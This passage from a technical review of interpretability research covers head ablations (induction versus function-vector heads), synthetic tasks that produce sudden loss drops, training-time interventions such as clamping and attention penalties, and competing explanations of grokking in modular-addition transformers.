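That relationship explains some of the earlier results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they repeated the test and kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The gap between the effects of these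 two ablations grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The order reversed on the older measure, which compares the loss at token 500 with the loss at token 50. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. The two papers measured different abilities under the same name, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

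The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, then tested them on few-shot prompts, whereas they chose induction heads by where those heads attend in a string of random tokens. Selecting heads by the outcome can make useless ones look important. If 1,000 heads had no real effect, and their measured effects varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 20 with the largest measured effects would average about 2.4 points. On fresh prompts, the average for those 20 would fall to about zero.

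Yin and Steinhardt guarded against this by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others, so the effect is not just noise. But the comparison between the two kinds of head was still uneven. A fairer one would also choose induction heads by how changing their output affects the model's answers.

### What random heads reveal

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found a task on which induction heads are indispensable. They built sequences from repeated chunks such as *b c a* and *c b a*, in which the token after *c* depends on the chunk. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. When they zeroed all the induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Zeroing the same number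 of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

The random heads are an essential control, because removing any part of a network may hurt it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) show how noisy that control can be. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text or on text with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text.

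They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and tested the models on simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word. The changes are percentages of each model's original score:

| Parameters | Training text | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13 billion | With copying | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
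| 0.5 billion | Ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5 billion | With copying | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
| 1 billion | Ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1 billion | With copying | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |

Induction heads mattered more than random heads in every row. Sabry and Belz also conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend most on induction heads, since their scores fell the most at each size. But the order reverses at 0.5 billion parameters if we subtract the effect of ablating random heads. In the smallest model, ablating random heads raised a score by 17%, which also suggests that differences of that size can be due to chance in that model.

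One set of random heads is therefore not enough. With 19 random ablations, a targeted ablation would do more damage than all of them by chance 1 time in 20. The random heads should come from the same layers as the targeted ones, because some layers are more fragile than others.

These results also don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's. Sabry and Belz removed the top induction heads, including any that also act as function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw a drop in that test too.

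The copying exercises did not improve few-shot learning. At the two smaller sizes, the models did about as well on the simple tasks with or without them, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained on ordinary text was clearly better. But at that size the exercises hadn't strengthened the induction heads, so the result doesn't show that extra induction heads are useless. The model trained on ordinary text had higher induction scores in its early layers. It had also seen more ordinary text, and its loss on such text was about 0.06 lower. Anyone who changes the data to promote a mechanism should check that the mechanism became stronger before judging its effect.

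### Architecture and backup heads

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three model designs at the 3-billion-parameter scale. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. A "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 during training by copying blocks of four. A "looped" model had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

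In every design, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, while removing induction heads did more to shrink the drop in loss from token 50 to token 500. But when a large share of the heads was removed, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from removing induction heads increased with position in the text. Late in the text, it exceeded the damage from removing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

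"Induction heads" is a loose label at these levels of ablation. The top 2% is 12 heads in each model, so the top 20% is about 120, and many of those will have shown little induction behaviour.

The looped model also shows a weakness in the older score. Its loss fell more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model's did, but was higher at the end of the text. A model can improve on this score by getting worse at token 50. For example, losses of 2.8 and 2.3 give a larger drop than losses of 2.6 and 2.2, although the second model is better at both positions. Researchers should report both losses as well as the difference.

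Growing a model copies its heads, which complicates ablation. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. When several heads can do the same job, removing one may have no effect because the others compensate. For example, a model might score 90% with either of two heads and 25% with neither. Neither head would seem to matter if they were removed one at a time. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either one lowers the score by 65 points, and the two effects add up to 130 points, twice the drop from removing both. Removing heads individually and together distinguishes these cases.

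### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Compensation can also happen over a whole training run, and only a training ablation can reveal it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of its heads suddenly specialise in grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's grammar improves abruptly. Both changes fall within a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. They remain abrupt under continuous measures, so the abruptness is not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

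To test whether the attention pattern matters, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the sum uses the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers measured grammar with BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50%. The results are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

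| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention throughout training, the model still averaged 17 points above chance, compared with 24 without the penalty, so it must have learned much of the grammar in another way. The 7-point loss is only about twice its standard error. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar.

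A penalty may also do general damage unrelated to grammar. The model with rewarded attention had an even higher ordinary loss, but its BLiMP score did not fall, so higher loss alone doesn't explain the penalised model's lower grammar score. A more direct control would penalise attention between random pairs of words at similar distances.

Brief suppression did not hurt grammar, and the 1-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance. It slightly lowered the ordinary loss, but Chen and colleagues had picked 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss among the durations they tried, and the advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty was lifted mattered more. Syntactic attention appeared earlier and more strongly than usual after a short suppression, but never rose suddenly after a long one. The worst models came from lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while the network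 was abruptly learning some other strategy.

### From a part's role to the cause of a jump

Ablating BERT after training could not have shown how much of its grammar depends on learning this pattern. Chen and colleagues explain that a network may build other computations around a structure it learns early, including some that cancel the structure's side effects. Removing the structure then breaks the network, even if the network would have done well without ever learning it.

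The opposite mistake is to dismiss a part because the finished model no longer needs it. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time. The finished models rely on function-vector heads for few-shot accuracy, but function-vector scores began to rise only at around step 16,000, and did so gradually. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, while no function-vector head turned into an induction head.

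Induction heads may therefore have produced the early improvement and then been replaced by a better mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt favour this explanation but present it as a conjecture. Another explanation they consider is that the heads took on more functions, and their induction scores fell because their attention became more spread out. They had only eight checkpoints per model, so the timings are approximate.

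Repeating the ablation at successive checkpoints would show when few-shot learning depended on induction heads. It still wouldn't show whether function-vector heads could have formed without them. For that, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training. The experiment could start from a checkpoint saved just before induction heads form and continue the training in several ways:

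| Continuation | If induction heads cause the early rise in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The rise comes at the usual time |
| Induction attention penalised | The rise is delayed, smaller or absent |
| An equally strong penalty on unrelated attention | The rise comes at nearly the usual time |
| Penalty on induction attention lifted later | The rise follows soon after, unless the network has lost the chance to learn it |
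| Smeared keys, from the start of a separate run | The rise comes earlier |

If the rise still happened at the usual time without induction heads, some other change must have caused both the rise and the heads. If the rise disappeared but function-vector heads still formed later, induction heads helped early on but were not a necessary step towards the final mechanism. Each continuation needs to be run with several seeds.

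## Designing a synthetic task that shows a sudden transition

With a synthetic task, the experimenter often knows in advance what a network that has learned the rule should look like inside, which is rarely possible with natural text. Designing such a task involves five choices, best made in this order:

1. Pick one thing the network has to learn that might cause a jump, such as finding the relevant token in a long sequence. Keep everything else in the task easy.
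2. Pick the quantity to vary, such as the length of the sequence, and write down how the jump should move when it changes.
3. Decide between a fixed set of examples and an unlimited supply. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise them long before it learns the rule, and the late improvement that follows, known as grokking, is a different kind of jump. Fresh examples at every step rule this out, and the training score then doubles as a test score.
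4. Work out the correct mechanism, and a way to measure how much of it the network has built before the score moves.
5. Plan an intervention that should remove the jump or bring it forward if the suspected cause is right, and a similar one that should do neither.

It also helps to calculate beforehand the loss each shortcut would produce. If the network's loss levels off at one of these values, it has probably learned that shortcut.

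### Moving-window sums

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on a task that follows this plan closely. The network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, then a separator, and has to produce 16 numbers. The first output is a copy of the first input. Every later output is the sum of the input at the same position and the input before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). Here is an example with four inputs instead of 16:

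| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 14 + 9 = 23 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Output | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The main difficulty in the task is finding which two inputs matter for each output, so we know the correct attention pattern. The main network had one layer and one attention head, and it used linear attention because standard attention can itself slow learning. Each training step used 256 new sequences from about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, so the network almost never saw the same one twice.

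The obvious shortcut is to copy the first number and guess the rest, which gets about 12% of the outputs right. The loss also covers the random inputs, which no network can predict, so it can't fall to zero. Averaged over the 32 tokens the network predicts, the lowest possible loss is 1.30, and the shortcut gives about 2.63.

### Repeated outputs and hidden progress

The loss barely moved for a long time, then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network got the first output right and did poorly on the others.

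The network's wrong answers were also repetitive. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs equal to the next one rose to about 0.8, compared with about 0.06 in correct answers. The network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it holds at each position, came to point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached about 0.95 across all output positions except the first. Neither pattern was present before training.

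Gopalani and Hu tracked the attention pattern with a simple fraction:

attention progress = attention on the correct positions / attention on all positions

They used absolute values because linear attention can be negative. The fraction rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, more gradually than accuracy did. Between steps 50 and 150, the fraction increased noticeably and repetition and similarity began to fall, while the loss hardly changed.

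This shows that the network was making progress during the plateau, but not that slow attention caused the plateau. To test that, they intervened during training:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start | Shorter plateau, with similarity peaking briefly at about 0.6 |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | Much longer plateau, with prolonged repetition |
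| Fix the attention and embedding weights at their final values and train the rest | No significant plateau |
| Fix the multilayer perceptron at its final values and train the rest | Plateau remains |
| Fix the embeddings and output layer at their final values and train the rest | Plateau remains |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network. Multiplying by 10 also worked when it started at step 25, 50 or 75. The similarity fell immediately, and the network then converged on the solution.

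These results are strong evidence that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. However, linear attention weights need not sum to one, so multiplying some of them by 10 also strengthens the signal passing through the layer. A further control that multiplies the weights at the same number of incorrect positions by 10 would show how much this matters.

The role of the similar representations is less certain. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes a different synthetic task, in which the representations of networks trained in the ordinary way did not fully collapse, yet these networks stayed on a plateau for about as long as networks whose representations did. Similar representations may therefore accompany a plateau without determining how long it lasts.

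### Why attention starts slowly

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an answer using an even simpler task. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each a list of d numbers. The target is the last vector multiplied by a fixed set of weights, so the network must learn both which vector to attend to and which weights to apply.

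At first, the network attends to all positions equally. With 512 positions, the relevant one gets only 0.2% of the attention, so the weights receive a very faint signal. Attention initially receives no signal, because attending to the right position doesn't reduce the error until the weights have started to improve. After that, improvement in either one strengthens the signal for the other, so the loss eventually falls fast.

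Near the start of training, the equations are approximately

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d) and da/dt = w/(T√d)

Here w measures how far the weights have moved towards the correct ones, and a is how far the relevant position's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero. Every rate is divided by T√d, so the plateau's duration is roughly proportional to T√d. Doubling the sequence length or quadrupling d roughly doubles it.

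This explanation also predicts that repeated data should help, and Zucchet and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition. In the first, the relevant vector appears B times in the same sequence. The network gives it B times as much attention from the start, and the plateau shrinks to about 1/B of its length. In the second, one particular vector fills the relevant position in a fraction p of the sequences. The network learns what to do with that vector first, which draws attention to the right position and speeds up learning for all the others. In theory, this shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), or about 1.8 when d = 256 and p = 0.1. Both kinds of repetition use newly drawn sequences rather than several passes over a fixed set of examples.

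They then turned to ordinary transformers and a harder task, associative recall. The network is given pairs of tokens, such as D K, F M and H R, followed by F, and must output M. Repeating the queried pair within a sequence made the ability appear about four times sooner, and querying two particular tokens more often made it appear about twice as soon. They measured both effects on test data without repetition.

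Too much repetition reduced accuracy on unrepeated data because it created a new shortcut. If the queried pair appears several times and the others only once, the network can pick the most frequent value. Accuracy on the training data still rose sooner, so anyone who varies repetition needs a test set without repeated pairs.

### Fixing activations during training

A network usually solves associative recall with an induction head and a previous-token head, so several parts have to form before any of them is much use. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated these parts with a method they call clamping. From the first training step onward, they set chosen activations (the values passing through the network) to what a perfect mechanism would produce, and let everything else learn as usual.

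Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and should equal 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², so gradient descent pushes a upwards with strength (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this push is only about 0.01, and they barely move for a long time before the output jumps towards 1. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, the initial push on a is 1 − a = 0.9, about 90 times as strong, and a approaches 1 smoothly. The jump occurs because the speed at which each number learns depends on the other two.

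The real task used images of handwritten characters. A sequence showed two images, each followed by a randomly assigned label, then repeated one of the characters and asked for its label. There were five labels, so blind guessing would score 20%. A two-layer transformer without multilayer perceptrons levelled off at about 50%, because it had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence. It then rose to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with different parts clamped:

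| Parts held at correct values | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first-layer operation | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label, including the first layer | Smooth, with no plateau |
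| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth |

They concluded that the sharp drop comes mainly from three components: the first layer, which marks each label with the image before it; the step that matches the final image to that mark; and the step that copies the label. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. The split also explained why the drop came later with more image classes, which slowed the matching, and with more labels, which slowed the copying.

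Training with the other components already in place showed that the copying component can learn smoothly. Measurements on checkpoints from a normal run would have missed this. Copying still appeared to jump when the loss was measured on each checkpoint with the attention corrected to always find the right label. In a normal run, copying learns slowly until the other components improve.

Clamping the weights instead of the activations can give misleading results. In one test, a trained first layer was copied into a new network, and only the second layer was trained. Learning was much faster when the first layer came from a run with the same seed as the new network, even though first layers from other seeds did the same job. The second layer has to learn where the first layer stores its information, which depends on the starting weights. The same problem weakens one of Gopalani and Hu's comparisons.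 A trained multilayer perceptron may have failed to shorten the plateau because the new attention layer had to learn to supply information in exactly the form the perceptron had been trained to use.

Clamping activations has its own limitations. The first-layer clamp made the remaining task a little easier than usual, because the second layer received the first layer's information separately from the original tokens, whereas a normal network mixes the two. The clamping experiments also focused on a single induction head, although the full network developed several.

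### A threshold in an artificial language

Some jumps may depend less on the parts of a network than on whether it has been trained on enough facts to connect them. Lubana and colleagues designed an artificial language to test this idea. Its grammar generates sentences as strings of parts of speech, using rules with fixed probabilities. For example, a verb phrase is a linking verb and a description 40% of the time, a verb with a preposition and an object 40% of the time, and two verb phrases joined together 20% of the time.

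A graph then determines which words can fill the slots. It has 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided equally into ten classes. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences use only 15% of the valid pairs, so the network has to infer the rest.

The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps, well before the jump in matching subjects, verbs and objects described earlier. Its accuracy at matching descriptions to entities stayed slightly above 10%, the level of choosing a class at random, until roughly 10,000 steps, then climbed to 30–35%. By the team's formula, a network that had memorised every pair in the training data would reach only about 25%, so this one must have inferred some valid pairs it had never seen.

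The proposed explanation is percolation, the sudden joining of small clusters into a large one as someone adds random links to a graph. Each entity and property is a point, and each pair that appears in training adds a link. Suppose the network has read that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer is stoic. "Lawyer" and "walks" are now connected by a path of three links, although no sentence has contained both. With few links, most points belong to small, separate clusters. A large cluster starts to form when the proportion of possible links present passes

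p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| is the number of properties. There are |E||K| possible links, so the threshold is about √(|E||K|) links, or roughly 4,000 here. If the network gains links at a steady rate, the step at which it begins to generalise should be proportional to √|K|.

To test this, Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the transition by a factor of 1.6. When they plotted accuracy against the training step divided by √|K|, the transitions in matching descriptions lined up, as predicted. The earlier stages of learning, which don't depend on the number of descriptions, did not shift and so serve as a control.

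For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the transition point was instead proportional to |K|^1.5, which delays it by a factor of about 4.2 over the same range. The team has no explanation for this yet.

The theory also fails to predict where the transition occurs. About a quarter of sentences are descriptive, so with 128 sentences per step, the network sees 4,000 pairs after only about 130 steps. By 10,000 steps, it has seen 320,000, counting repeats. The network may have to see a pair several times to learn it. If it takes four times, as the team assumes elsewhere, the predicted threshold moves to about 7,300 steps, which is much closer to the observed transition. But the number of steps to the transition should then grow roughly as |K|^0.85, not |K|^0.5. The match in the exponent is encouraging, but the theory needs a better account of how the number of pairs seen relates to the number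 learned.

Measuring the largest cluster inside the network would test the theory more directly. Lubana and colleagues say this is difficult, so they used scores that should roughly track its size. They add that these scores may need rescaling on the vertical axis too. Each extra adjustment makes curves of similar shape easier to line up. A stricter test would estimate the transition step in every run, then fit the exponent and report its uncertainty. The team ran three seeds per setting.

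### Choice of task, optimiser and mechanism

Researchers may choose the tasks for all these experiments because they show sudden transitions. The best check is to also publish the versions without a sudden transition, which show what one requires. Gopalani and Hu found only very brief plateaus when a network had to copy or reverse a sequence, and no noticeable plateau in the loss when it only had to repeat the first number. In associative recall, Zucchet and colleagues saw sharp transitions only when the sequences were long enough or the vocabulary large enough.

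Testing the proposed cause on someone else's task also helps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that steering attention to the correct positions almost eliminated the plateau on a quite different task, where each output depends on a few scattered input bits.

A designer can also accidentally build the stages into the data. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), the task ranks positions by importance, and the networks learn the attention patterns one after another. Making all positions equally important would show whether the ranking produces the stages.

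Results may also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Most of these experiments used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Gopalani and Hu still saw a jump with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same step size to every weight. In Zucchet and colleagues' regression task, SGD took up to nearly 100 times as long as Adam. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 2.1 times as long with SGD and 1.5 times as long with Adam. A different optimiser may therefore still produce a jump, but with a different formula for its timing.

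The relative learning speeds of the layers can also matter. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) describes networks in which freezing the deeper layers partway through training stopped the loss from falling, while unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. The network kept learning useful features in both cases. A plateau like this depends as much on how the network was trained as on how hard the task is.

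To check for such effects, researchers should repeat the main experiment with a second optimiser and several learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each step). With SGD and small steps, halving the learning rate should roughly double the number of steps on the plateau. If it doesn't, the step size itself is affecting the result.

A third objection is that the same task may have several solutions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found four in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The network could either estimate a chain's statistics from the input sequence or recognise the chain as one it had memorised. For either approach, it could count how often each state occurred or how often each state followed another.

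The solution the model used depended on how many chains were in the training data and how long it had trained. With many chains, it switched abruptly from counting single states to counting pairs. With few chains, it started to memorise them and moved gradually from single states to pairs. With an intermediate number, it first learned a method that worked on new chains, then abandoned it and memorised the training chains. Two laboratories using this task could therefore disagree about whether learning is abrupt because they chose different numbers of chains.

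Gibson and colleagues used a check that works for other tasks too:

1. List the plausible solutions and calculate what each would predict for every input.
2. Compare the network's predictions with each list, on both the training chains and new ones.
3. Measure attention patterns that would distinguish the solutions.
4. Replace the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average, to find which connections the network uses.

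Step 2 needs the new chains because it may be hard to tell from the training chains alone whether a network has memorised them or learned the general method.

### From the synthetic task to natural text

In these experiments, the researcher can change the suspected cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the timing of the jump shifts as predicted. This can establish what causes a jump in a particular setting, but not how common that cause is in natural data. Zucchet and colleagues point out that even simple networks without attention can learn abruptly, so a jump in a language model need not come from attention. Their theory also covers only jumps during training, whereas most examples of emergence in large models appear on plots of performance against training compute.

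*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a plateau in which models learning facts from biographies relied mainly on the sentence template and neglected the person it described. Accuracy then rose sharply. Relying on the template resembles the shortcut in the moving-window task, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that slow attention caused the plateau. Natural language also has no single correct attention pattern, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* notes, so researchers can't test this by multiplying attention on the correct positions by 10 and checking whether the plateau gets shorter.

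## Tracing what forms before a jump: the case of modular addition

The jump in small transformers that learn to add numbers modulo a prime is one of the best understood in any neural network. Researchers know which algorithm the trained network uses and can measure how much of it is present at each checkpoint. These networks grok, meaning they fit their training data early and generalise to new examples much later. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the delay, and there are now enough experiments to compare them.

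### Fitting first and generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete equations such as a ÷ b = c, modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11. For division, they trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half.

In their best-known run, training accuracy became nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly rose above chance until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps.

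Power and colleagues trained that run without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, because they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay. On one task, it more than halved the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Smaller training sets also delayed generalisation. When the training set contained 25 to 30% of the equations, each percentage point removed added 40 to 50% to the median time to generalise, so going from 30% to 25% would make that time about five to eight times as long.

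A report of grokking, or of its absence, should include the data split, the weight decay and the training budget. If the best-known run had stopped at 50,000 steps, it would have looked like a complete failure to generalise.

### Adding numbers on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a one-layer transformer uses to add modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

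The network represents each number as a position on a dial. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, and passing the top of the dial takes care of the "modulo". The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and the whole number k sets the frequency of the wave.
2. The attention heads and the multilayer perceptron multiply these values to find the position of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine.
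3. The output layer scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

In 3 + 5 modulo 7, with w = 2π/7, setting c = 1 makes a + b − c equal to 7, which is a full turn, so the score is 1. Setting c = 2 gives 6, one position short of a full turn, and the score is about 0.62.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
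| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sum of scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second row shows why using several frequencies helps. All the waves peak at the right answer, but their other high points fall in different places and tend to cancel. This matters more with 113 positions, where a single wave barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two waves together give it about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer.

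The main network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Networks trained with four other seeds used three or four each, mostly different ones.

Nanda and colleagues also ablated the waves, because periodic patterns in the weights would not prove that the network uses them. When they removed everything except the five key frequencies from the main network's output scores, the loss fell by 70%. In the other four networks, they removed the key frequencies themselves, and the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 from uniform guessing.

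### Restricted loss and excluded loss

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. Nanda and colleagues turned their two ablations into two such measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output scores. It falls as the wave algorithm becomes able to solve the task by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while memorisation is enough to answer the training examples, and rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

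In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm formed gradually over about 8,000 epochs, with almost no sign of it in the ordinary loss curves. Test loss dropped suddenly, and only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Suppose, for a new pair of numbers, the waves give the right answer a score of 6 while leftover memorisation gives a wrong answer a score of 10. If these are the only two candidates, the right answer has a probability of about 2%. If cleanup reduces the wrong answer's score to 2, the probability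 becomes 98%, although the waves haven't changed.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. This describes circuit formation well but cleanup less well, because the sum of squared weights also fell sharply during cleanup. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, since test loss is a continuous measure. It is a separate question whether the drop would sharpen into a true phase transition in larger networks.

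Another of their experiments shows that the abruptness and the delay have different causes. A transformer trained on five-digit addition, with fresh examples at every step, improved in abrupt stages, roughly one per digit of the answer, but its training and test losses fell together. With only 700 training examples, the test loss fell much later than the training loss. Limited data therefore caused the delay but does not explain the abruptness.

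### Competing circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that follows the general rule. The memorising circuit forms sooner, but the general one is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually shifts from the first circuit to the second.

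The theory predicts a critical size for the training set. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the general rule takes weights of the same size however many examples there are. Suppose memorising 1,000 examples takes weights of total size 20, memorising 2,000 takes 40, and the general rule takes 32. If the weight size needed for memorising grows in proportion to the number of examples, the general rule needs smaller weights than memorising above 1,600 examples.

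Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that a network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size. They call this effect ungrokking and believed nobody had reported it before. To test the prediction, they trained networks on the full addition table, then on small subsets of it. As the subsets got smaller, test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero around a certain size, which was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted.

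These networks had already seen the whole table, so ordinary forgetting could explain some of the loss of accuracy. Forgetting less easily explains why the threshold is so sharp or why it does not depend on weight decay.

They also looked for semi-grokking, in which a network near the critical size generalises late and only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it, and the researchers suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

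The main gap in the theory is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the best-known run from 2022. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits.

### A late start to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first fits the training data using its initial features, which are the internal quantities it computes from its input. In this "lazy" stage, the weights move so little that the features hardly change, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. It generalises later, once it learns features that suit the task.

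If this theory is right, anything that makes a network lazier should lengthen the delay. One way to make a network lazier is to multiply its output by a large constant α. If α is 100, the weights need to change only about a hundredth as much to fit the data, so the features stay close to their random starting values. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger α lengthened the delay and a small α eliminated it. Changing α alone also removed grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

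They derived the range of training set sizes in which this can happen for a simpler task. The input has D dimensions, and the target depends on the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. A fully lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, but one that learns the direction needs only about D. Ignoring constant factors, if D = 100, a network trained on 1,000 examples can fit them early but can't generalise until it has learned the direction.

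Their strongest evidence against theories based on weight decay comes from a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic with squared error. It grokked without weight decay, and its weights grew during training.

Large starting weights also make a network lazier, which may explain an earlier result from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), who produced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok* and attributed it to the size of the weights. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal role of weight size as unclear.

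### Numerical failure of the softmax

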